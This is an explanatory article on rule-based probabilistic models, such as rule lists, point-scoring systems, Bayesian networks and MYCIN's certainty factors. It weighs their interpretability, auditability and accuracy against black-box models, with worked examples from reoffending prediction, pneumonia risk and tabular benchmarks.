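# Are rule-based probabilistic models more interpretable than black-box models, and what does auditing them require?

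## What are rule-based probabilistic models, and what would make one interpretable?

A rule-based probabilistic model consists of explicit if-then rules, tables or short program statements, with probabilities attached to the outcomes. Doctors use such models to estimate a patient's risk of stroke, and researchers have built others to predict who will default on a loan or commit another crime. Experts wrote the early ones by hand; algorithms now learn many of them from records of past cases. Researchers usually contrast these models with neural networks, which compute their outputs through many numerical weights that have no readable labels. Many researchers hold that people can understand and audit rule-based models but not neural networks. How far this is true depends on what "understand" and "audit" mean, and writers have used both words in several ways.

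### A rule list for reoffending

The simplest member of the family is the rule list, a sequence of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first rule that fits the case. This invented example estimates the probability that police will arrest a released person again within two years:

1. If the person has more than three prior arrests, the probability is 0.70.
2. Otherwise, if the person is under 21, the probability is 0.20.
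3. Otherwise, the probability is 0.10.

Adam is 19 and has five prior arrests. The first rule applies to him, so his probability is 0.70 regardless of his age. Ben is also 19 but has one prior arrest. The first rule does not apply to him but the second does, so his probability is 0.20.

Real lists look much the same. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, learned one from records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts reoffending within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no reoffending for everyone else. That list gives only yes-or-no predictions, but Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, learned lists that give probabilities. In their list for the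 passengers of the Titanic, the first rule gives adult men a 21% chance of survival. The later rules therefore apply only to women and children, and give 44% for third class, 96% for first class and 88% for the rest.

Letham and colleagues get these figures by counting the past cases that reach a rule and adding one imaginary case for each possible outcome. If 98 people in the records had more than three prior arrests and police arrested 69 of them again, the estimated probability of another arrest would be (69 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 0.70.

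### The rest of the family

A decision tree tests a condition at each branching point and sends the case down the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The reoffending list is a small tree that tests arrests first and, if that condition isn't met, tests age. Angelino and colleagues note that every rule list is a decision tree and every tree has an equivalent rule list.

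The rules in a rule set have no order, and several may fit the same case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from lending. The model refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, or at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent trades. One match is enough for a refusal, so it doesn't matter how many rules match. When rules give probabilities, the model needs a way to set the probability for a case that fits several rules. Adam, for example, would fit both a rule that gives 0.70 for more than three arrests and a rule that gives its own probability for everyone under 21. Yang (2024), in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, pools the two groups, so Adam's probability is the share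 of people fitting either rule who were arrested again. If every case that fits one rule also fits the other, Yang uses only the narrower rule.

A point-scoring system adds up small whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. The best-known medical example may be CHADS2, which doctors use for patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. Rudin shows a system for predicting arrest within three years of release, in which an age of 18 to 24 adds a point, an age of 40 or more subtracts one, and various kinds of prior arrest add more. The predicted risk is 11.9% at −1 points, 26.9% at 0, 50.0% at 1 and 95.3% at the maximum of 4. A 20-year-old with no prior arrests therefore has a predicted risk of 50.0%, and a 45-year-old with none has 11.9%. The percentages follow the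 formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), but a user only has to add the points and look up the risk in a table.

In a Bayesian network, the rules are tables of probabilities. The model is a graph of variables connected by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (2025) uses a version of the standard teaching example, a burglar alarm. A burglary has a probability of 1% and an earthquake 10%, either one sets off the alarm, and the alarm makes the phone ring with a probability of 99%. The probability of a full set of values, one for each variable, is the product of one entry from each table. The probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm and a ringing phone is therefore 0.01 × 0.90 × 1 × 0.99, or about 0.009.

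Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing without the alarm, and we know only that it is ringing. The probability of an earthquake is then about 84.7%. A rule list states its predictions directly, but this number isn't in any of the Bayesian network's tables. To calculate it, we add up the probabilities of every combination of events that includes a ringing phone, then work out what share of that total includes an earthquake.

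*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) describes a probabilistic program as an ordinary program with two additions, a "sample" statement that draws a random value and an "observe" statement that blocks every run that conflicts with the evidence. In its example, a program tosses two fair coins and keeps only the runs with at least one head, which leaves three results with a probability of one third each. *smProbLog* (2023) writes an alarm network as three facts with probabilities (burglary 0.1, earthquake 0.2, neighbour at home 0.5) and three rules without probabilities. A burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and the neighbour calls if the alarm sounds and the neighbour is at home. The alarm therefore sounds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the neighbour calls with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.

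However, code can express almost anything. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes a range from scientific simulators, in which every intermediate result has a meaning, to abstract models that are much less interpretable by design. Its examples of probabilistic programs include a neural network.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Rudin separates two reasons people call a model a black box. It may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep it secret. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because they are too complicated, even when the developer has published every weight. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because it is secret. It takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company released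 it.

The reoffending list would become a black box, with no change to its rules, if a company moved it to its own server and sent the courts only a number. For Adam the result would be much the same as with a neural network, but publishing the list would solve the problem, while publishing the network would do little. Rudin observes that outsiders at least know which variables go into a complicated public model, whereas they may be unable even to submit test cases to a secret one. If they can submit test cases, they can soon work out the rules of a short model, and a few dozen made-up people would be enough to reveal both thresholds in the reoffending list. Rudin points out that this gives vendors a reason to make their models more complicated than they need to be.

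### What "interpretable" can mean

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human can understand. This definition doesn't specify which human must understand the model, or how to test whether they do. Rudin, who wants interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, because different fields need different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) instead distinguishes several properties that the word can refer to, and a model can have some of them without the others.

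A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The reoffending list is simulatable. For larger models, Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the length of a single calculation. A tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but anyone can work out a single answer in ten steps.

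Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The reoffending list would lose decomposability if we replaced "more than three prior arrests" with "factor 17 above 0.4", where factor 17 is some blend of survey answers, but it would remain just as easy to simulate. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, can be decomposable but hard to simulate. With 5,000 plainly named inputs, every weight has a meaning, but the sum is too long to do by hand. Lipton warns that these meanings can also be fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

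Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, whether the model has five inputs or 5,000. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning. The method of Angelino and colleagues offers a comparable guarantee for rule lists. It searches for the list that minimizes training error plus a penalty for each rule, and stops only when it can certify that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower total. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

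Lipton uses "post-hoc interpretability" to mean useful information about a model's output that a separate method supplies afterwards, perhaps as a sentence, a picture or a set of similar cases. Neural networks can have this without the other kinds of interpretability. Lipton thinks the same is true of people, since they may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. The risk is that an explanation can be believable but wrong about the model. For example, "He is young and has a long record" sounds like a good account of Adam's 0.70, but his age played no part in it. Researchers use the word fidelity for how often an explanation agrees with what the model computes.

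Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. An unwieldy rule list, a deep tree or a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. To confirm that the last rule in a list of 3,000 applies, a reader would first have to check that the other 2,999 do not. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) concludes from this that designers cannot assume a model is interpretable because of its type and have to work to make it so.

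Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tasks that can test whether a person understands a model. In forward simulation, the participant sees an explanation (which may be the model itself) and an input, and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Given Adam's details, the right answer is 0.70 even if he never commits another crime. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and has to name a change to the input that would alter it. For Adam, a record of three arrests would lower the output to 0.20, while being ten years older would change nothing. For Ben, turning 21 would be enough to halve the output.

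### Understanding, access and checking

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. It distinguishes this from transparency, the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, which means making the system's workings understandable to people. Both help an audit, but a system may be auditable without them. *AuditMAI* (2024) emphasizes that an auditor must be able to obtain accurate and relevant evidence that answers concrete questions. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Drawing on these sources, we can call a system auditable if an independent examiner, with stated access and resources, can check stated claims about it and find its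 faults.

If the vendor of the reoffending list printed it in a brochure, Adam's lawyer would understand it within a minute. But without access to the court's software, she couldn't tell whether it follows the brochure or whether a clerk entered the right number of arrests. If a different vendor gave her the complete code and weights of a large neural network, she could compute a score for anyone but would have no idea how the network produced it.

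Even with the list, the code and proof that the court uses both, she still cannot tell whether 0.70 is correct, because that is a claim about people and the code holds no record of them. She needs to know what happened to many people with more than three prior arrests. If police arrested 35 out of 50 again, the rate is 70% with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 700 out of 1,000, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

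She also can't tell from the rules whether the list gives two groups different average scores. Suppose everyone is over 21, and 30% of one group and 10% of the other have more than three prior arrests. The average score is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.28 in the first group and 0.16 in the second. The rules don't mention either group, and the gap of 0.12 depends on who comes before the court.

An examiner with the model's scores and the later arrests could do all of this checking on a model that nobody understands. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested what such an examiner needs. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with a known gap between two groups, and then trained other neural networks to act as auditors and estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates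 more than access to the classifier's inner layers did. In a second task, the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and access to the inner layers was decisive.

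## Why do some researchers want them for high-stakes decisions?

Judges, doctors and lenders use predictive models in decisions that can cost people their liberty, their health or their savings. Many of these models are black boxes, and the usual remedy is to add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin thinks developers should use interpretable models instead. The argument has three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot agree perfectly with a black box. If it did, we could keep the explanation and throw the black box away.
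2. An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model computes.
3. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns make sense on their own (age, blood pressure, number of arrests), an interpretable model usually loses little or no accuracy.

Rudin concludes that using a black box for a high-stakes decision needs a justification, and that developers rarely give one because they assume more complex models are more accurate. By 2019, Rudin had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and lending, and none had needed a black box. The argument depends mostly on the premise that black boxes aren't much more accurate. If they were, a hospital could reasonably accept one that nobody understood in order to prevent more deaths.

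### What a post-hoc explanation can get wrong

Suppose a simple explanation model gives the same answer as a black box for 90% of people. For the other 10%, it explains a decision that the black box didn't make. Even where the two answers match, the reasons may differ. Imagine a town where everyone in one group has more than three prior arrests and nobody in the other group does. The invented reoffending list gives 0.70 to anyone with more than three arrests, so "members of the first group get 0.70" would match its scores perfectly. But the list doesn't use group membership, so changing a person's group on the form wouldn't change their score.

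Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use. ProPublica reporters fitted a simple formula to the scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS doesn't seem to follow a formula of that shape. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, a formula of the wrong shape can give weight to race even if COMPAS gives it none.

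Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, but it doesn't show how the network used those parts. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

The first premise holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker for a statement about one decision. A bank can tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, and it can check this by running the model again. The statement is exactly true, even though nobody could use it to replace the model. Rudin objects that such statements may not help. Paying off debt might reverse the decision, but so might a better-paid job, and the bank doesn't know which is easier for her. With a short, readable model,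 she could see every change that would get her the loan and choose for herself.

### The asthma rule

The second premise is that people can read what a model has learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example of why this matters, a US project from the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear model. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

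One rule that another method learned from the same records was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide whom to admit would have meant sending home patients like those who had survived because of hospital care.

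The neural network had been trained on the same records, so it had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They judged the network too risky for patients and preferred logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

An accuracy test would not have caught the problem. Researchers usually test a model on records set aside from the same source, and patients with asthma did well in those records too. A model that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma therefore scores better on such a test than one that doesn't. To see the mistake, someone had to read the rule and know how the hospitals treated asthma, because a reader without that knowledge might have taken the rule for a medical discovery.

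Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia records with an additive model, which gives each input its own curve, adds up the values and can include terms for a few pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern appeared again, but a doctor could have removed it by editing one term. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly above that of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, so choosing the interpretable model no longer meant giving up accuracy, as it had in the original study.

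Researchers can find some of these faults without an interpretable model. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and described the X-ray equipment. Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have been enough to expose this.

Reading a model can also help researchers make the next one more accurate. Rudin worked to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more when they read a model, found a mistake in the data or in their assumptions, and trained again.

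### Three rules against 130 questions

The best-known test of the third premise compares a short rule list with COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. They divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. In seven of the ten rounds, the list was nearly the same as the Broward County list described earlier, with rules for the youngest men, people in their early twenties with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The main difference was that the second rule stopped at age 22 instead of 23. In the other three rounds, the list had one more rule, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

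The lists were right about 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS about 66.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful because the results varied by nearly two percentage points from round to round. Angelino and colleagues also trained random forests and several other standard methods on the same records and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

The comparison favours the lists in one way, because they learned from Broward County's own records, whereas experts designed COMPAS in advance. Angelino and colleagues also had to convert COMPAS's 1-to-10 score into a yes or no, and counted 5 or more as a yes. The random forests started with no advantage over the lists and used only the same few facts about age, sex and criminal record, so the experiment doesn't show what a black box could do with the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. It does show that COMPAS itself got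 no visible benefit from its more than 130 inputs.

Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, the chance of at least one error in 130 answers is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With three inputs, it is about 3%. But people can still miscalculate a simple public formula. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit.

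Rudin sees another advantage of rule lists in court. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but some may not know they have to. Anyone who reads the rule list can see that it doesn't include the current crime.

Angelino and colleagues' readable rule lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black people than for white people, as COMPAS did. This happened even though none of the best lists included race when the algorithm was allowed to use it. On average, Black people in these records were younger and had more past crimes than white people (4.4 compared with 2.6), so rules about age and past crimes flagged more of them. This explanation is easy to find because the list is short, but it doesn't settle whether a court should accept the result.

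### Why an accurate simple model often exists

It may seem surprising that three rules can match a random forest. Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. To define it formally, let F be a class of models, let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest error. For a tolerance θ chosen by the analyst, the Rashomon set is

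R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

If the best model has an error of 34% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F with an error of 35% or less.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose the most accurate weight for a prior arrest in a point-scoring system is 1.37, but we want a whole number that a clerk can add up. We can use 1 if the error stays within the tolerance for every weight from 0.8 to 1.9, but no whole number works if it does so only from 1.30 to 1.45. Any range wider than 1 must contain a whole number. In work first released in 2019, Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove more generally that the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model if the set is wide enough and every complicated model has a simple model close to it.

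This is a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset. Analysts can rarely measure the Rashomon set of a complicated model class directly. Very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data, and Rudin infers from this that the sets are often large.

Noise in the data helps explain why. Suppose one model is wrong about 5% of people and another about 15%. If chance events that no model can predict then reverse the outcome for 30% of people, the first model's error rises to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 32%, and the second's to 36%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so with a tolerance of five points, the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

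Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a second effect, which works through analysts' choices, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*. When outcomes are noisy, a complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in the training data and then does worse on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test their models and switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the possible models perform almost as well as the best one.

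The danger of fitting accidents grows with the number of models to choose from. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard bound. If an algorithm picks one of N models after seeing n cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Angelino and colleagues had about 122 candidate conditions, which allow about 28 million lists of three rules. With 6,907 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is about 4 percentage points for these lists, compared with about 22 for a class of 2^1000 models. The bound describes the worst case, and large models often do far better. Still, it shows why a short list's performance on past cases is a fairly reliable guide to its performance on future ones.

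One difficulty for this argument is that simple models compete best where nobody can predict very well, as with reoffending. Models in the Rashomon set can also disagree about individuals. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, the three-rule list predicts "no new charge", while the longer list that appeared in three of the ten rounds predicts "new charge". Rudin welcomes this variety because it lets experts choose the model that makes most sense to them, but their choice can also change a person's prediction.

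### Comparisons across many datasets

Results from one county can't show whether interpretable models are accurate in general. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. Their claim covers more than rule-based models, because they also count additive models and some specially designed neural networks as interpretable.

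In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

A much-quoted figure seems to extend this to many fields, but the published results of the large benchmark behind it are close to the reverse. The best black box beat the best readable model on 68.89% of the benchmark's 90 datasets. Yet INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article by researchers who ran the benchmark, reports that a readable model could replace a black box with no loss of accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the figure. The articles may be counting small losses as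 no loss, but they don't give a threshold.

The detailed results are still fairly encouraging for readable models. Although the researchers severely limited these models, to at most seven rules, leaves or weights, they performed only a little worse than the black boxes on most datasets, but much worse on a few. The gap tended to be smaller where the data were noisier, which is consistent with the Rashomon argument. The researchers also found that small models trained on the predictions of the best black box did slightly better on average than those trained on the real outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise.

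That benchmark is older than the current neural networks for tables. Developers train many of these in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user then supplies past cases with their outcomes and a new case, and the network predicts the new case's outcome without further training. *TabPFN Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which studies a prominent family of these networks, describes them as accurate but opaque. Its experiments found some interpretable structure, but researchers still understand little of how the networks reach a prediction.

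*TabArena* (2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and ranks them by Elo rating, where the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The best neural network scored 1,569, an additive model called the explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 1,292 and linear models scored 919. These ratings imply that the network would beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets and a linear model on about 98%.

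By October 2026 the gap had widened. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on another neural model for tables, reproduces that month's leaderboard for the same 51 datasets. The best neural model scored 1,957 and the EBM 1,254, which implies that the neural model wins on about 98% of datasets.

Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. The leaderboard also compares each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset, which was on average about 21% lower than the EBM's. *TabArena* defines the error on yes-or-no problems as 1 minus the AUC, the measure used in the pneumonia study. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.80, an error 21% lower means an AUC of about 0.84. Hospitals may disagree about whether that improvement is worth having.

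A similar pattern now appears in lending, where the additive model did so well in 2018. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). The newest pretrained networks had the best average results, and their advantage was largest on datasets with few records or few defaults. Rudin and Carlson reported in 2019 that most methods perform about equally well when the variables are meaningful and developers tune the methods properly, but this no longer holds for average accuracy on benchmarks.

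These benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they can't measure the kind of improvement that Rudin's team made by reading a model and repairing the data. The 16 models in *TabArena* also include no rule list, point-scoring system or single small tree, so the results for EBMs and linear models are only a rough guide to how those three types would perform.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods, including small trees, on 216 datasets, but compared them only with one another. EBMs and methods that search for a short formula usually did best at predicting a number, but no method was reliably ahead at choosing between two categories, which is the task in most of the decisions discussed here. A developer who tries one kind of interpretable model and finds it inaccurate may therefore have picked the wrong kind for the data.

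### Images and language

The accuracy claim fails for rules about raw data such as pixels, sounds and words. Unlike a person's prior arrests, the brightness of a single pixel means nothing on its own. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel in a photograph of a dog, but the photograph still shows the same dog. Rudin and Carlson explain that the networks used for images detect the same small patterns, such as edges and textures, anywhere in the picture. A rule list over single pixels can't practically do this.

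Text poses a similar problem because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. INSEAD Knowledge lists face recognition, medical imaging and chatbots among the applications where a black box may be the only feasible option.

For images, Rudin offers a different kind of interpretable model. One network identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs and adding up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin reports about the same accuracy as for the original black box. But a person can read only the last stage, because ordinary network layers still determine what counts as similar, and nobody can follow those layers as they could follow a rule list.

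Tabular data can also have this problem. A column that records whether an X-ray shows fluid in the lungs makes sense to a doctor because a person or another model has already interpreted the image. If a neural network did so, a reader can follow how the rule list uses its answer, but not how the network reached it.

### Who should have to justify the choice

Rudin suggests two policies. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The newer benchmarks make the choice more important. A lender whose neural network is even slightly more accurate would satisfy the strict rule. Under the reporting rule, a regulator would at least know the size of the gap.

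Either policy would place some burden on developers. Finding the best short model is computationally hard, although Angelino and colleagues' method takes less than a minute on the Broward County data. Billa and colleagues found that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train than standard methods. Developers also need experts who can tell whether a rule makes sense. A company can't easily charge for each prediction once its customers know the three rules, so Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model.

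Rudin and colleagues think advertising can do without interpretable models, and so can tasks where a person can easily check the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. They also expect that people will sometimes trust a model less after reading it, which they regard as a benefit. Their argument assumes that people understand interpretable models better than black boxes, but Bell and colleagues (2022) did not find them clearly easier to explain.

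How much accuracy to give up depends on the decision. A black box that is right one percentage point more often makes 100 fewer mistakes in 10,000 cases. A hospital should weigh that gain against faults like the asthma rule, which could harm many patients without lowering the model's score on any test that uses the hospital's own records.

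## Do rules stay independent once they carry probabilities?

A doctor can object to the asthma rule without reading the rest of the model. If people could judge every rule this way, an auditor could check a model with 50 rules by checking each rule separately. If the rules affect one another, she may also have to check combinations, and 50 rules form 1,225 pairs and more than a quadrillion groups of any size.

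A system is modular if you can change one part without disturbing the others. The builders of early expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, often cited modularity as a reason for using rules. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Horvitz and Heckerman note that modular rules are easier to collect from experts, explain and maintain, and that these benefits make it tempting to assume modularity where it doesn't hold.

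### Two kinds of modularity

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) separates two properties that earlier writers had treated as one. Rules have syntactic modularity if people can add or delete one without editing the rest. They have semantic modularity if a rule's meaning and strength stay the same regardless of the other rules and what else we know.

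Rules without probabilities are usually easy to add and delete, and they are usually also modular in the semantic sense, meaning that nothing else we learn changes their conclusions. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, whatever else we learn about them. Rules with probabilities are just as easy to add and delete, but Heckerman and Horvitz argue in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* that they are rarely modular in the semantic sense. The abstract of the copy posted online in 2013 misprints "certainty" as "uncertainty", so it appears to say that uncertain rules have both properties.

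In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman traces the difference to hidden exceptions. A burglary doesn't always set off an alarm, because the battery may be flat or the burglar may have cut a wire. A probability sums up all these exceptions in one number, which may change when we learn something about one of them.

### How MYCIN combined its rules

The main example in this debate is MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. Each of its rules had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 measuring how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a conclusion. Positive factors raised belief, negative factors lowered it, and 0 left it unchanged.

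Heckerman explains the method with a story about a Mr Holmes. His neighbour Dr Watson, a practical joker, phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, then reports the same thing. Three rules cover the case:

1. If Watson reports the alarm, it is ringing (0.5).
2. If Gibbons reports the alarm, it is ringing (0.9).
3. If the alarm is ringing, there has been a burglary (0.99).

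When two positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, MYCIN's formula combines them as a + b − ab. The two calls give the alarm a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The method then multiplies the factors along the chain from the alarm to the burglary, which gives 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

Heckerman showed that these numbers can be interpreted in terms of probabilities. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is false. In the story, Watson calls with a probability of 80% if the alarm is ringing and 40% if it isn't, which is a ratio of 2. For Gibbons, the probabilities are 40% and 4%, which is a ratio of 10. A ratio λ of 1 or more corresponds to a certainty factor of (λ − 1)/λ, and a smaller ratio to λ − 1. The two calls therefore have factors of 1/2 and 9/10,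 as in the rules. If the calls are independent pieces of evidence, we can multiply their ratios to get 20, which corresponds to a factor of 19/20, or 0.95. MYCIN's formula gives the same value.

A certainty factor measures a change in belief, not a probability, so it is easy to misread. In Heckerman's figures, the probability of a burglary is 1 in 10,000 before anyone calls. The two calls multiply the odds by about 16, which corresponds to the certainty factor of 0.94, but they raise the probability only to about 1 in 600. An auditor who took 0.94 as the probability of a burglary would overestimate it more than 500-fold.

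MYCIN's developers made a similar mistake. According to Horvitz and Heckerman, they collected probabilities from experts and then combined them as if they were changes in belief. Their original definition of a positive certainty factor was the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible:

(P(conclusion given evidence) − P(conclusion)) / (1 − P(conclusion)).

This factor depends on what we already know, even when the pieces of evidence are independent, so no single number is right for the rule. Suppose a disease has a probability of 1%, and a symptom is 99 times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't. The symptom raises the probability to 50%, so its factor is 0.49/0.99, or about 0.49. If a blood test had already raised the probability to 50%, the same symptom would raise it to 99%, and its factor would be 0.49/0.50 = 0.98.

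### What the arithmetic assumes

The likelihood-ratio reading repairs the definition, but it also shows which assumptions the formulas require. To combine two pieces of evidence with a + b − ab, we have to assume that they are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. For the neighbours' calls, this means that once we know whether the alarm is ringing, hearing from Watson doesn't change the probability that Gibbons will call. That is plausible unless they talk to each other.

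Independence is much less plausible for news reports. *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*, D'Ambrosio's reply to Heckerman and Horvitz from the late 1980s, gives an example about the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A radio report that thousands have died justifies a belief of 0.7. A newspaper report of the same strength raises it to 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.91. We then learn that both reports came from one unconfirmed telephone interview, so the second added nothing and the belief should return to 0.7. An auditor could not find this error by checking the rules separately, because each report justifies a belief of 0.7 on its own.

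D'Ambrosio's program handles the case by recording "these reports are independent" as an explicit assumption. When it receives evidence of a common source, it withdraws the assumption and recalculates. An auditor can also read the assumption and question it, whereas in MYCIN it is implicit in the formula.

### The jelly-bean jars

Sometimes no choice of numbers will make the rules work. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1987) describe three jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one white bean and one black, jar 2 holds two white and jar 3 holds two black. Someone hands you a jar at random. You can't look inside, but you can repeatedly draw a bean, note its colour and put it back.

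Suppose beans are drawn from one of three equally likely jars. Jar 1 holds equal numbers of black and white beans, jar 2 holds only white beans, and jar 3 holds only black beans. Consider the rule "if the bean is black, this is jar 1". If the first bean is black, jar 2 is impossible and jar 3 becomes more likely, but the probability of jar 1 stays at one third. The rule's certainty factor, which measures the change in belief, should therefore be 0. If the first bean is white and the second is black, the white bean rules out jar 3 and the black one rules out jar 2, so the jar must be jar 1 and the factor should be 1. The rule can't be correct in both cases because it has only one certainty factor, and the right value depends on the earlier draw.

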